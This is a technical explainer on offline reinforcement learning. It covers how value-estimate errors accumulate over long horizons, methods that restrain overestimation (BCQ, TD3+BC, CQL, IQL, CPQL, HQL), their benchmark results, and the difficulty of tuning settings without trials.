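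The paper's explanation extends the throttle example to many dimensions. Networks built from ReLU units, a common type, tend to become linear outside their data, so a value that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising. With many action dimensions, an upward trend in just one of them can draw the policy away from the recorded actions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, limits how high the values can go, but it hardly changed where the maximum was.

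Extreme actions are sometimes right, as in an emergency stop, so these figures alone are not proof that the chosen actions were bad. But full force is unlikely to be the best action in nearly every state of four such different datasets.

### Why behaviour cloning is free of this error

Behaviour cloning trains a network to match the recorded actions, which stay the same throughout training, and never maximises a learned value. The network can still be badly wrong in states that no driver visited, but training doesn't select actions for their overestimated values or use a wrong output as the target for another state. Behaviour cloning performed best when Fujimoto, Meger and Precup trained several methods on the expert's data in their imitation condition.

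Maximisation bias can still affect the evaluation of behaviour cloning. An engineer who trains ten clones, tests each on a few drives and reports the best score will probably report one that is too high. This error occurs once, after training, and there is no bootstrapping to compound it.

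## How value errors accumulate over long horizons

Maximisation bias is one source of error in value estimates. Bootstrapping passes any error that remains after training, whatever its source, back to the estimates for earlier steps. How much of it reaches the first step depends on the horizon H.

### One-step errors add up

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive the total exactly for a simple case. Suppose that the policy always takes the same action in a given state and that outcomes are not random, so a drive is a single chain of H steps. Let Qₕ be the true value at step h of this chain and Q̂ₕ the network's estimate. The *one-step error* is the difference between an estimate and its own target:

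eₕ = Q̂ₕ − (rₕ + Q̂ₕ₊₁).

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, Qₕ = rₕ + Qₕ₊₁. Subtracting this gives

eₕ = (Q̂ₕ − Qₕ) − (Q̂ₕ₊₁ − Qₕ₊₁).

The value error at step h is therefore eₕ plus the value error at step h + 1, which is eₕ₊₁ plus the value error at step h + 2, and so on. After the last step there is nothing left to earn and no error, so

Q̂ₕ − Qₕ = eₕ + eₕ₊₁ + … + e_H.

For example, if each of three steps has a reward of 1, the true values are 3, 2 and 1. If the network estimates 3.3, 2.2 and 1.1, each estimate differs from its target by only 0.1, but the first is 0.3 above the true value. The formula holds for any network at any point in training. If outcomes are random, it holds on average over the routes the policy might take.

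### Why a small training loss proves little

Suppose H = 1,000 and each one-step error has size 0.1. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, they mostly cancel, and the value error at the first step has a typical size of 0.1 × √1,000, or about 3.2. If every one-step error is +0.1, the value error is 100.

| | Independent errors, average zero | All errors +0.1 |
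|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Value error at the first step, H = 1,000 | about 3.2 | 100 |
| Value error at the first step, H = 4,000 | about 6.3 | 400 |
| H = 1,000 with a discount of 0.99 | about 0.7 | 10 |

The training loss is the average squared one-step error, so it is 0.01 in both columns and for both horizons. An engineer who watches only the loss cannot tell an error of 3.2 from one of 400. When the horizon quadruples, keeping the first estimate equally accurate requires a loss four times smaller if the errors are independent, and sixteen times smaller if they all have the same sign.

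Errors can all have the same sign. Maximisation bias, for example, pushes estimates upwards at every step. In an example from Xu and colleagues, every reward is negative and training shrinks the network's outputs slightly towards zero, so every one-step error is positive. Errors that tend to alternate in sign, by contrast, cancel more than independent errors do. A lookup table trained until it fits every target exactly has no one-step errors.

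Discounting limits the accumulated error by giving later errors less weight, but it also gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only about 0.00004 of its value, so the agent practically ignores a goal that distant.

The loss is also an average over the recorded states, so it does not measure errors in states that only the policy being evaluated would visit.

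Errors shared by every action don't change how the actions compare. Two actions whose routes rejoin after five steps share all later errors, so only the first five errors on each route affect the comparison. If the routes never rejoin, errors at every step can affect it.

### A combination lock with up to 4,096 states

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether neural networks accumulate errors like this in practice. Their combination-lock task has H states in a line and two actions per state. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the end. Because the learned policy is deterministic, an agent that chooses the wrong action in any state will repeat the mistake each time it returns there and never reach the end.

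They compared ordinary DQN with a version that uses 64-step targets. An *n-step target* adds up n recorded rewards before it adds a value estimate:

rₕ + rₕ₊₁ + … + rₕ₊ₙ₋₁ + max over a′ of Q̂(sₕ₊ₙ, a′).

In a lock with 4,096 states, information about the end has to pass through about 4,096 estimates with one-step targets, but only about 64 with 64-step targets. Both versions used double Q-learning, and their data covered both actions in every state.

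The training losses were similar, but the one-step version's value estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end. Its success rate also fell faster as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network helped little or not at all.

However, the test favoured long targets. Each recorded segment consisted of either 64 correct actions or 64 wrong ones, so a target that began with a correct action contained no later mistakes.

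### From a million to a billion transitions

Park and colleagues then used four simulated robot tasks. In one, an arm has to move eight cubes into place. In two others, it has to solve a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the last, a humanoid has to walk through a giant maze. The datasets ranged from 1 million transitions, a standard size, to 1 billion.

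To remove coverage problems, the researchers gave the policies exact positions instead of camera images and dropped test goals that seemed to require generalising beyond the data. They also checked that the same methods could solve smaller versions, with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripted demonstrator. Missing actions are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the larger versions.

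The standard methods still levelled off far below 100%. One of them, SAC+BC, adds to SAC a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. On the 20-button puzzle it succeeded in 17% of attempts with 1 million transitions, 19% with both 10 million and 100 million, and 16% with 1 billion. It usually reached one of the five test goals and never reached the other four. Networks with up to 591 million parameters, about 35 times the default size, did better on some tasks but also levelled off or got worse. Transformers, ten Q-networks instead of two, and five times as much training also did not solve the problem across the four tasks.

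Shortening the horizon helped much more. The simplest change was to give SAC+BC n-step targets, with n set to 25 or 50. Park and colleagues also introduced SHARSA, which works on two levels. A cloned high-level policy proposes 32 subgoals, each a state 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a Q-function picks the best. A cloned low-level policy then chooses actions to reach it. The Q-function estimates the value of the *recorded* behaviour, with n-step targets, so training never searches for the best unrecorded action. "Double" SHARSA also uses a Q-function to choose among low-level actions. These are the success rates with 100 million transitions:

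| Task | SAC+BC | SAC+BC, n-step | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 36% | 22% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 71% | 96% | 94% |
| 24-button puzzle | 14% | 21% | 64% | 72% |
| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 53% | 68% |

The two versions of SAC+BC use the same networks and differ only in the length of their targets and in their penalties, which were tuned separately. Their scores on the 20-button puzzle and the maze are therefore good evidence that long chains of estimates had limited the method's performance.

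On the cubes, however, longer targets made no difference, while a two-level cloned policy that learned no values reached 26%. Accumulated value error therefore cannot be the only obstacle in that task. Park and colleagues argue that a single policy also has to learn how the right action depends on a distant goal, and that subgoals make this simpler. SHARSA's score on the cubes fell to 21% with a billion transitions, so more data did not always help it either.

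### The cost of longer targets

An n-step target adds up the rewards the recorded driver received, so it includes the effects of the driver's mistakes. Suppose the driver changed lanes well but braked for no reason two seconds later. A one-step target for the lane change stops before the braking and uses the value of a better action in that state. A 64-step target includes the braking, so changing lanes looks worse than it is. More records from the same driver do not correct this, because the driver's mistakes always lower the total.

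Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the squared value error at the first step:

(H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A².

L is the training loss, and A is the average return lost per recorded action compared with the policy's own choice. As n increases, the first term shrinks because there are fewer estimates in the chain, while the second grows because the targets contain more recorded actions. The formula assumes that the remaining training errors are roughly independent.

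Suppose again that H = 1,000 and L = 0.01, and for simplicity that L does not change with n. If each mistake costs 1, a careful driver who makes one mistake every 1,000 actions has A = 0.001, and a careless driver who makes one every 100 actions has A = 0.01.

| Length of target, n | Value error, careful driver | Value error, careless driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

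The n-step targets work best with a large n on the careful driver's data and with n = 1 on the careless driver's. Real data often contain both kinds of driving, sometimes within the same minute, so no single n suits every transition. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their n-step methods assume the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short segments.

### Stopping at doubtful actions

Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL) decides separately at each recorded action whether the target should continue. A cloned policy proposes a few alternatives, usually four. If the Q-function rates the recorded action at least as highly as the best alternative, the target continues through it. Otherwise the target stops there and uses a value estimate. Leaving out the discount, the target is

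Yₕ = rₕ + V(sₕ₊₁) + c × (Yₕ₊₁ − Q̂(sₕ₊₁, aₕ₊₁)),

where V is the estimated value of the policy's own choice and c is 1 if the recorded action at step h + 1 passes the test and 0 if it fails. With c = 0 this is the one-step target. With c = 1, V and Q̂ roughly cancel if the recorded action is about as good as the policy's own choice, which leaves rₕ + Yₕ₊₁. In the lane-change example, the target would include the recorded rewards up to the needless braking and then stop.

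Xu and colleagues tested the rule on locks with 512 to 4,096 states and corrupted some of the recorded segments with wrong actions. Any corruption made the 64-step targets inaccurate. At every horizon, HQL's values were more accurate than those of either fixed length.

On the clean data, the error with one-step targets grew about a thousandfold between the shortest and the longest lock. If the one-step errors had stayed the same size, their sum could have grown at most about eightfold. The one-step errors must therefore have grown by a factor of a hundred or more, so a long horizon can also make each target harder to fit.

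On six groups of simulated robot tasks, HQL averaged 74% after a million training steps on recorded data and a million more with online practice. The best fixed-length method, which used eight-step targets, averaged 49% after the same amount of training. Before the online practice, HQL averaged 40%. Removing the test while keeping everything else the same produced the weakest method, which is good evidence that the test matters.

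A version that chooses 25 actions at a time reached 82% on eight tasks lasting up to 5,000 steps, also after online practice. Fixed targets of 100 steps reached 53% and fixed targets of 200 steps reached 46%, as the trade-off would suggest. However, each method had only one run per task.

HQL's success is less clearly due to shortening the chain. Xu and colleagues found that 77% of its targets covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six. The average is below 1.5 steps, which by their formula would reduce the accumulated error by less than a fifth. They conclude that HQL's advantage comes from choosing which targets to extend. That choice also depends on the Q-function being trained, so the target continues through a bad recorded action if the function overrates it.

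### What good coverage cannot guarantee

Two theoretical results show that, without further assumptions, even a better algorithm could not always learn accurate values from data with good coverage. The experiments do not settle this question.

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) assume that every policy's Q-function is an exact weighted sum of d known features, such as speed or distance, and that the data cover all d features as evenly as possible. In ordinary supervised learning, this would be enough to estimate the weights from a moderate number of examples. But they construct tasks of H steps in which any offline method needs about (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's value with reasonable accuracy.

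The construction has d/2 ordinary states at each step and one special state that never appears in the data. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features under one action, divided by √(d/2). If the value estimates for that action are 0.01 too high in every ordinary state, the estimate for the special state is 0.01 × √(d/2) too high. The same action leads from every ordinary state to the next step's special state. The larger error therefore enters the targets for the ordinary states one step earlier, and it is multiplied by √(d/2) again in that step's special state.

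With eight features, the error doubles at every step. Over 20 steps it grows about a millionfold, and the number of samples needed is roughly 4²⁰, or about a trillion. The one-step errors still add up as before, but those in the special states grow exponentially. The result also applies to finding a good policy. If the first action chooses between a safe reward of 0.5 and entering this task, the learner has to estimate the task's value to choose well.

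One could object that these data cover the features but miss some states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires much better coverage, with no policy producing any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as the data do. This is stricter than a limit on C*, which concerns only the optimal policy. The learner also has only two candidate Q-functions to choose from, one of which is correct for every policy.

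Any method still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With 10¹⁸ possible states, which is few compared with the number of possible camera images, choosing between two candidates takes on the order of a million samples. The cause is *over-coverage*, meaning that the data include states that no policy can reach. The learner does not know which states these are, and they create misleading correlations. The problem does not require a long horizon, since it can arise in tasks with only three steps.

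Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove a similar result for data collected by running policies in the task. For such data, the number of samples must grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage limit or the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

A stronger assumption about the candidate Q-functions, called *completeness*, removes the difficulty. It requires the Bellman target computed from any candidate to be a candidate too, so the learner can represent every target it might need to fit during training. With completeness and good coverage, the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially with the horizon or depends on the number of states. But adding a single function to the candidates can break completeness, so a larger network does not necessarily satisfy it. Wang and colleagues show that data close enough to what the evaluated policy would produce are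 also sufficient.

These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that driving or robot tasks resemble them. But they rule out any general guarantee that assumes only good data coverage and a network able to represent the right values.

### Forward through states, backward through targets

A cloned policy's mistakes affect the states it visits later. If it steers too wide at step 100 of 1,000, the mistake changes the next state and can affect all 900 remaining steps. Value errors instead spread to earlier steps, through the training targets. An overestimate at step 900 enters the target for step 899, then affects the target for step 898, and can eventually distort the estimates for all 899 earlier steps before the agent has acted.

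A cloned policy is most reliable at the start of an episode, while it is still in the expert's states, but early mistakes are also the most dangerous. In value learning, estimates tend to be most reliable near the end, where few other estimates enter their targets, but errors there can spread back through the most time steps. Action chunks therefore help a cloned policy by reducing how often it reacts to its own deviations, while n-step targets help value learning by reducing the number of estimates between a reward and the first step.

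Value overestimation and covariate shift can combine in an offline RL agent. A value error that has propagated back to the first step can make a bad action look best, and that action can lead the agent into states that the log does not cover.

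## How offline RL restrains overestimation

An offline learner can't test the actions it overrates, so offline methods limit which actions it may choose or how highly it may value them. Each limit also discourages some good actions.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a fork. The left path ends immediately with a reward of 0.4. The right path leads to a closed door, where pushing earns 1 and turning back earns 0. Human operators went left and right equally often, but at the door they pushed only 20% of the time, so their average reward was 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The best plan is to go right and push. The robot could also ram the door at full speed, which would earn 0, but no operator tried this. If the network extrapolates a value of 5 for ramming, ordinary Q-learning sends the robot right to ram the door. A remedy has to prevent this while still letting the robot learn to push, even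 though pushing is rare in the data.

### Choosing among likely actions

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) together with their diagnosis of extrapolation error. BCQ trains a generator network to sample actions like those recorded in a given state. To act, it draws n actions from the generator, uses another network to shift each by at most Φ towards a higher Q-value, and takes the resulting action with the highest Q-value.

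The training target uses candidates drawn the same way in the next state. BCQ has two Q-networks and gives more weight, w, to the smaller of their two estimates:

r + γ × max over candidates of [w × smaller estimate + (1 − w) × larger estimate].

With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ is behaviour cloning. As n and Φ grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

If outcomes are deterministic and the values are kept in a table, choosing only among recorded actions finds the best policy the log supports. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. In the example, the robot goes right and pushes.

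With neural networks, the result depends on the accuracy of the generator. If it is accurate, ten draws at the door include a push 89% of the time. But if the generator mistakenly produces a ram once in a hundred draws, a ram appears in about 10% of sets of ten draws and 63% of sets of a hundred, and the Q-function ranks it highest whenever it appears. A larger n therefore makes both rare good actions and the generator's errors more likely to appear among the draws. In practice, BCQ coped well when Fujimoto and colleagues gave it 100,000 transitions from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise, and it clearly outperformed this demonstrator.

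### Adding a cloning term

A simpler way to stay near the data is to penalise distance from the recorded action. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this by changing one line of TD3, a standard online method with two Q-networks and a policy network. Their method, TD3+BC, trains the policy to maximise the average of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

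where a is the recorded action. The Q-networks train as in TD3. As *SelfBC* (2024) sets out, the target adds a little noise to the policy's next action and uses the smaller of the two estimates for it. Each training step draws a batch of transitions, updates the Q-networks and, at intervals, the policy.

The size of Q depends on the rewards, so a fixed λ would weight Q against imitation differently in each task. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value. They tested the method on D4RL, a standard set of offline datasets on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Across 15 datasets for simulated running, hopping and walking robots, TD3+BC matched the best earlier method. It trained in 39 minutes, while conservative Q-learning took over four hours. Changing the 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but 1 and 4 lowered the score on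 some datasets.

The cloning term keeps pulling after it has done its job. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the recorded actions are not the best ones, the policy settles somewhere between the two. In its test problem, an action is a pair of numbers, the best action is (0, 0), and the recorded actions centre on (2, 2). The true value is minus the squared distance from (0, 0), and the learner knows it exactly. The trade-off is then best at

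(2, 2) / (1 + λ).

If the recorded actions all lie close to (2, 2), the average absolute value is about 8, and TD3+BC's rule gives λ ≈ 0.31. The policy stops at about (1.52, 1.52), a quarter of the way to the optimum. Better value estimates or more records from the same source would not move it further. In the experiment, policies trained with two other forms of cloning penalty also stopped short of the optimum, although one came closer.

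The paper's remedy, PAR, sometimes replaces the recorded action in the cloning term with the action of a slowly updated copy of the policy. It does this when the copy's action is better aligned with the direction in which Q increases. It also gives a substitute less weight if its value is unusual for the state. On nine D4RL datasets, PAR raised TD3+BC's average from 75.3 to 87.7. Without the weighting, the average was 74.3, lower than with no replacement, so the pull toward recorded actions was protecting the policy as well as limiting it.

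### Flow and diffusion policies

A squared penalty also works poorly when good drivers choose different actions. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest average penalty is to drive straight into it. Diffusion policies and the related flow policies can represent both choices without averaging them.

Such a policy builds each action through a series of small changes, and it is hard to train to maximise Q because the training signal has to pass back through all of them. FQL, a flow method from 2025, avoids this by training a separate network that produces the action in one step. QIPO, also from 2025, trains the flow itself to favour valuable actions. On the same nine datasets, the PAR paper lists averages of 78.1 for FQL, 87.4 for QIPO and 82.4 for EDP, a diffusion method. Plain TD3+BC with PAR reached 87.7. A more flexible policy therefore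 isn't the only way to improve on TD3+BC, at least on these robots.

### Lower confidence bounds

Pessimistic methods change the values instead of the list of candidates. The simplest one scores an action by its average recorded reward minus a penalty that shrinks with the number of records, n. Take a penalty of 1/√n:

| | Times seen | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 100 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
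| Action B | 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Choosing the action with the highest average would select B. But two records are weak evidence, because an action that earns 1 only half the time still earns it twice in a row a quarter of the time.

The score is a *lower confidence bound* if the penalty is at least as large as the error in the average. In that case,

true value of the chosen action ≥ its score ≥ score of the best action ≥ true value of the best action − 2 × penalty of the best action.

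The loss no longer depends on overrated alternatives, only on how often the best action appears in the log. If A is best, the loss is at most 0.20. If B is best, the bound is 1.41, which is too large to guarantee anything, and the learner has passed over the better action.

For longer tasks, Rashidinejad and colleagues combine the penalty with the backward calculation of values. Starting from the last step, the learner computes for every state and action

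Q̂(s, a) = average recorded reward + average V̂ of the recorded next states − penalty,

and sets V̂(s) to the highest Q̂ in s. The penalties add up along a route, so the learner avoids routes with many poorly recorded steps. In the fork example, suppose there are 100 recorded runs, 50 of which reach the door and 10 of which include a push. With a penalty of 1/√n, pushing scores 0.68, going right 0.54 and going left 0.26, so the robot finds the best plan. With only 10 runs, one of which includes a push, the push scores 0 and the robot goes left.

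In a task with S states and n recorded runs, the gap to the optimal policy is guaranteed to be at most about √(H⁵·S·C*/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a refined penalty to lower this bound to √(H³·S·C*/n), which matches the best any method can guarantee. For H = 100, the first bound requires 10,000 times as many runs as the second to guarantee the same accuracy.

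When there is only one decision and C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the records, and Rashidinejad and colleagues show that taking the most common action is then far more reliable than pessimism. If the best action has a 90% share, the chance that it fails to be the most common among 100 records is negligible, while a learner that uses a lower confidence bound can still choose another action because of a lucky run of rewards. But the learner would have to know that C* is below 2, and it cannot find this out from the log.

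### Disagreement between networks

Counts are useless for camera images, since almost no image occurs twice. One substitute is to train several Q-networks from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a sign of thin data. SAC-N, an offline version of SAC, uses N networks and puts the lowest of their estimates in the target:

r + γ × min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′),

plus a term that rewards varied actions.

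As in double Q-learning, the networks may share errors, so a variant called EDAC trains them to differ in how their values change with the action. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) write in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that reliable estimates often need a large ensemble, which takes a lot of computation, and that the networks can disagree because outcomes are random, even where data are plentiful.

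Taking the minimum separately for each action can also be too pessimistic. Suppose one network's estimates for two actions are 5 and 1, and another's are 1 and 5. A policy that takes each action half the time has an estimated value of 3 under both networks, but using the separate minimums gives 1. Chenreddy and Delage's method, ERSAC, instead uses a set of plausible values for all actions together and finds the worst case for the whole policy. If the set contains every combination of the networks' estimates, the result is the same as SAC-N. Smaller sets are less pessimistic, and a network that outputs a range of plausible values can replace the ensemble. Chenreddy and Delage report that ERSAC is more robust than the ensemble methods, including on data from cautious or reckless behaviour policies that systematically avoid some actions.

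Zhang and colleagues use the disagreement between only two value networks, which TD3+BC already has. Before using the policy's action in the target, they shift it slightly in the direction that raises a lower bound on its value. This bound is the average of the two estimates minus half their difference, which equals the smaller estimate. The method needs little extra computation, but it cannot detect a mistake that both networks make.

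### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs neither counts nor an ensemble. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss, which for one recorded pair becomes

½ (Q(s, a) − target)² + α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The sum runs over all actions a′, and its logarithm behaves like a smoothed maximum. Training therefore lowers the Q-values of actions that score highly and raises the Q-value of the recorded action. If an action is common in the data and has a high Q-value, the two effects roughly cancel. Each training step updates the Q-network with this loss and then, for continuous actions, moves a policy network towards actions with higher Q-values. The policy needs no cloning term.

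If a table holds the values, a slightly simpler version of the penalty gives an exact result. Each value equals its target minus

α × (π(a | s) / πᵇ(a | s) − 1),

where πᵇ is the behaviour policy. Suppose the robot always pushes the door, which operators did 20% of the time. With α = 0.1 the value of pushing falls by 0.1 × (1/0.2 − 1) = 0.4, from 1 to 0.6. That is still above the 0.4 on the left, so the robot goes right. Nothing in the records holds up the value of ramming, so the penalty can push it down as far as necessary. The value of turning back actually rises by 0.1, so not every estimate is a lower bound. But with a large enough α, the average over the actions that the policy takes is one.

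Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with the discounted returns that the policies really earned on three datasets for the hopping robot:

| Prediction minus true value | CQL | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-quality policy | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |
| Many policies from one training run | −11 | 15 million | 2,500 |
| Medium-quality and expert policies | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,000 |

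Only CQL's errors are negative. The ensembles had no penalty for leaving the data, and even 20 networks did not prevent enormous overestimates.

The drawback is excessive pessimism. With α = 0.4, the best compromise at the door is to push only 40% of the time, and the penalised value of going right is 0.3. The robot then prefers the left path, even though the right path is better and appears in its records. Penalties also add up through the targets, as other one-step errors do.

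CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the records, whereas the penalty in a lower confidence bound depends on how many times the action appears. Ten times as many runs from the same operators would leave CQL's penalty unchanged unless somebody lowered α. Mixing bad data with good makes the penalty on good actions larger. If the operators had pushed only 5% of the time, the penalty would be 19α instead of 4α. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL's score fell as the random share grew, though having fewer expert examples may account for part of the drop.

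### Conservative targets over several steps

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the need for a large α by changing the target. Their method, CPQL, keeps CQL's penalty but works backwards through short recorded segments, usually five steps long:

Yₕ = rₕ + γ × [(1 − m) × Q̂(sₕ₊₁, π(sₕ₊₁)) + m × Yₕ₊₁].

The mixing weight m is the same at every step, whereas HQL decides separately for each recorded action. Repeated updates lead to the value of a policy that follows the recorded behaviour with probability m and the learned policy otherwise. Unrecorded actions therefore have less influence on the targets, so a milder penalty is enough. In tests with the walking robot, CPQL's score varied much less with α than CQL's.

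The operators' mistakes now lower the values too. At the door, the mixture is worth 0.2m + (1 − m), which is 0.6 when m is 0.5. If m is above 0.75, the value drops below 0.4 and the robot goes left. Kim and Oh acknowledge that single-step targets can be better when the data are poor.

### Learning only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine presented in 2022, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action during training. It trains a second network, V(s), to estimate how good a state is if the agent takes one of the *better* recorded actions there. The loss for each record is

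τ × (Q(s, a) − V(s))² if Q(s, a) is above V(s),
(1 − τ) × (Q(s, a) − V(s))² if it is below.

With τ = 0.5, V is the average of the recorded actions' values. With τ = 0.9, the loss is nine times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, so V rises to the 0.9 *expectile* of those values. If the values 0 and 1 are equally common, the loss is smallest when 0.9 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × V, which gives V = 0.9.

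Training repeats three updates. The first fits V as above. The second fits Q to the target r + γV(s′), which contains no maximum over actions. The third trains the policy by behaviour cloning, weighting each recorded action by exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))) so that better actions count for more.

At the door, where 20% of the values are 1 and the rest are 0, the 0.9 expectile is 0.69. Going right therefore looks better than going left, and the value of 5 for ramming has no effect. But the policy is still a reweighted copy of the operators' behaviour. With β = 3, it pushes 83% of the time at the door and goes right 71% of the time at the fork, for an average return of 0.71. A larger β would bring the return closer to 1 but would also make the policy follow errors in Q more closely.

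The choice of τ involves a similar trade-off. If only 1% of the operators had pushed, the 0.9 expectile would be 0.08 and the robot would prefer the left. Raising τ to 0.99 would raise the expectile to 0.5, which is enough for the robot to find the push. However, a high τ also brings back maximisation bias, though only over recorded actions, because it favours estimates that are too high by chance. Suppose that two equally common actions are both worth 0.5, but noise makes their estimates 0 and 1. The 0.9 expectile is then 0.9, which is 0.4 too high.

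### One step of improvement

The most cautious use of a Q-function is to estimate the value of the recorded behaviour and improve on it only once. *Expert or not?* (2025) lists this approach, which it credits to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, as a separate family, because it never evaluates any policy except the one that produced the data. The target is

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the log shows next. After the estimates settle, the learner extracts a policy that favours actions with high Q while staying near the data, and then stops. Errors in the value of unrecorded actions can still mislead that final choice, so it needs one of the restraints above. But they never enter a target, so they cannot grow through bootstrapping.

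The one-step method misses plans that require the agent to do better than the operators more than once. The operators pushed the door so rarely that going right was worth only 0.2 under their policy. One step of improvement therefore chooses the left path, which earns 0.4. This is better than the operators' 0.3 but far below the 1 earned by going right and pushing the door. A second round would find that plan, because the first round has already learned to push at the door. IQL with τ = 0.5 learns the same values as the one-step method, and raising τ adds the effect of further rounds.

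### Benchmark scores in 2026

Kim and Oh published D4RL results for several of these methods in 2026. The averages below cover 15 datasets for running, hopping and walking robots, eight for a robot hand and six for a four-legged robot that has to cross a maze.

| Method | Walking and running | Robot hand | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 67.5 | 14.5 | 27.3 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 11.7 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 14.8 | 63.0 |
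| CPQL | 83.5 | 20.8 | 66.3 |

TD3+BC, CQL and IQL score nearly the same on the first group but very differently in the mazes, where no single recorded run shows the whole route and the learner has to join pieces of different runs. TD3+BC scored 0.2 or less in the two largest mazes, while IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5. The fork example is a small version of this problem, and a constant pull towards the average recorded action is a poor way to solve it.

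On the nine walking and running datasets that the PAR paper uses, CPQL averages 92.9. The best combination in that paper, PAR with a method that adjusts its cloning penalty to the state, averages 90.9. The CPQL and PAR papers list the same scores for TD3+BC on these datasets, so the comparison is reasonable. Comparisons with older papers are less reliable. Fujimoto and Gu reported 99.5 for TD3+BC on medium-quality hopping data, but both 2026 papers list 59.3, probably because they use a newer version of the datasets.

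All methods remain weak on most of the robot-hand tasks. CPQL scores about 70 at turning a pen, but between 0 and 2 at hammering and moving a ball. It improves results on other tasks, but offline RL is still not reliable in general.

### Choosing settings without trials

Every method here has at least one setting that controls how much it relies on the Q-function: n and Φ, λ, the size of the penalty, α, m or τ. In a strictly offline problem, an engineer cannot try several values on the robot and keep the best, and the obvious substitutes for doing so fail.

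The training loss does not help in choosing a setting, because it can be small even when value errors are large. Picking the setting with the highest *predicted* return is worse, since it rewards overestimation. Applied to the table of prediction errors, this rule would choose the two-network ensemble over CQL. Picking the setting whose actions are closest to the recorded ones always favours more cloning. In ordinary supervised training, engineers use validation error, measured on held-out data, to decide when to stop. Kumar and colleagues list the lack of any equivalent for offline RL as an open problem.

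How much this matters depends on the method. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained policies with many settings and calculated the expected score if an engineer tested only a few, chosen at random, and kept the best. These are the results for a robot hand learning to hammer from expert data. ReBRAC is the paper's improved version of TD3+BC.

| Policies tested | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC |
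|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.2 | 128.7 | 101.9 |
| 3 | 105.7 | 129.6 | 130.1 |
| 5 | 119.2 | 129.8 | 132.6 |

With a single attempt, IQL is clearly the best choice, and TD3+BC scores less than half as much. With three or more attempts, ReBRAC is slightly ahead. A benchmark that reports only the best setting would not show the single-attempt results, which are the ones that matter to someone who cannot test at all.

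Published settings often come from such tests. Fujimoto and Gu removed small implementation changes from CQL and another method, and performance dropped sharply on many datasets. They suspect the original researchers chose those changes with the same benchmark in mind. Similarly, PAR uses a different temperature for each type of walking and running data, so its scores depend on the engineer knowing what kind of data the log contains.

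Even with good settings, offline RL gives unpredictable results. Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy for ten episodes and found that, for every offline method they tested, the worst episode often scored far below the average. TD3 trained online showed little such variation. Scores also rose and fell across the last ten checkpoints of training, so the result depended on when training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies enter states the data do not cover. If so, the instability comes from covariate shift, which none of these restraints on action values removes.

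## Behaviour cloning and offline RL on the same data

Offline RL takes more work to set up than behaviour cloning (BC), and its results vary more from run to run. Whether it is worth the extra work depends largely on who or what produced the data, because a careless demonstrator leaves much more room for rewards to improve the policy than a perfect expert does.

### From expert data to exploratory data

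Rashidinejad and colleagues place offline datasets on a range from expert logs, which suit BC, to logs that cover every state and action, which ordinary Q-learning needs. Most real logs lie in between, and engineers often don't know where. C* measures how far a log is from the expert end, where C* equals 1.

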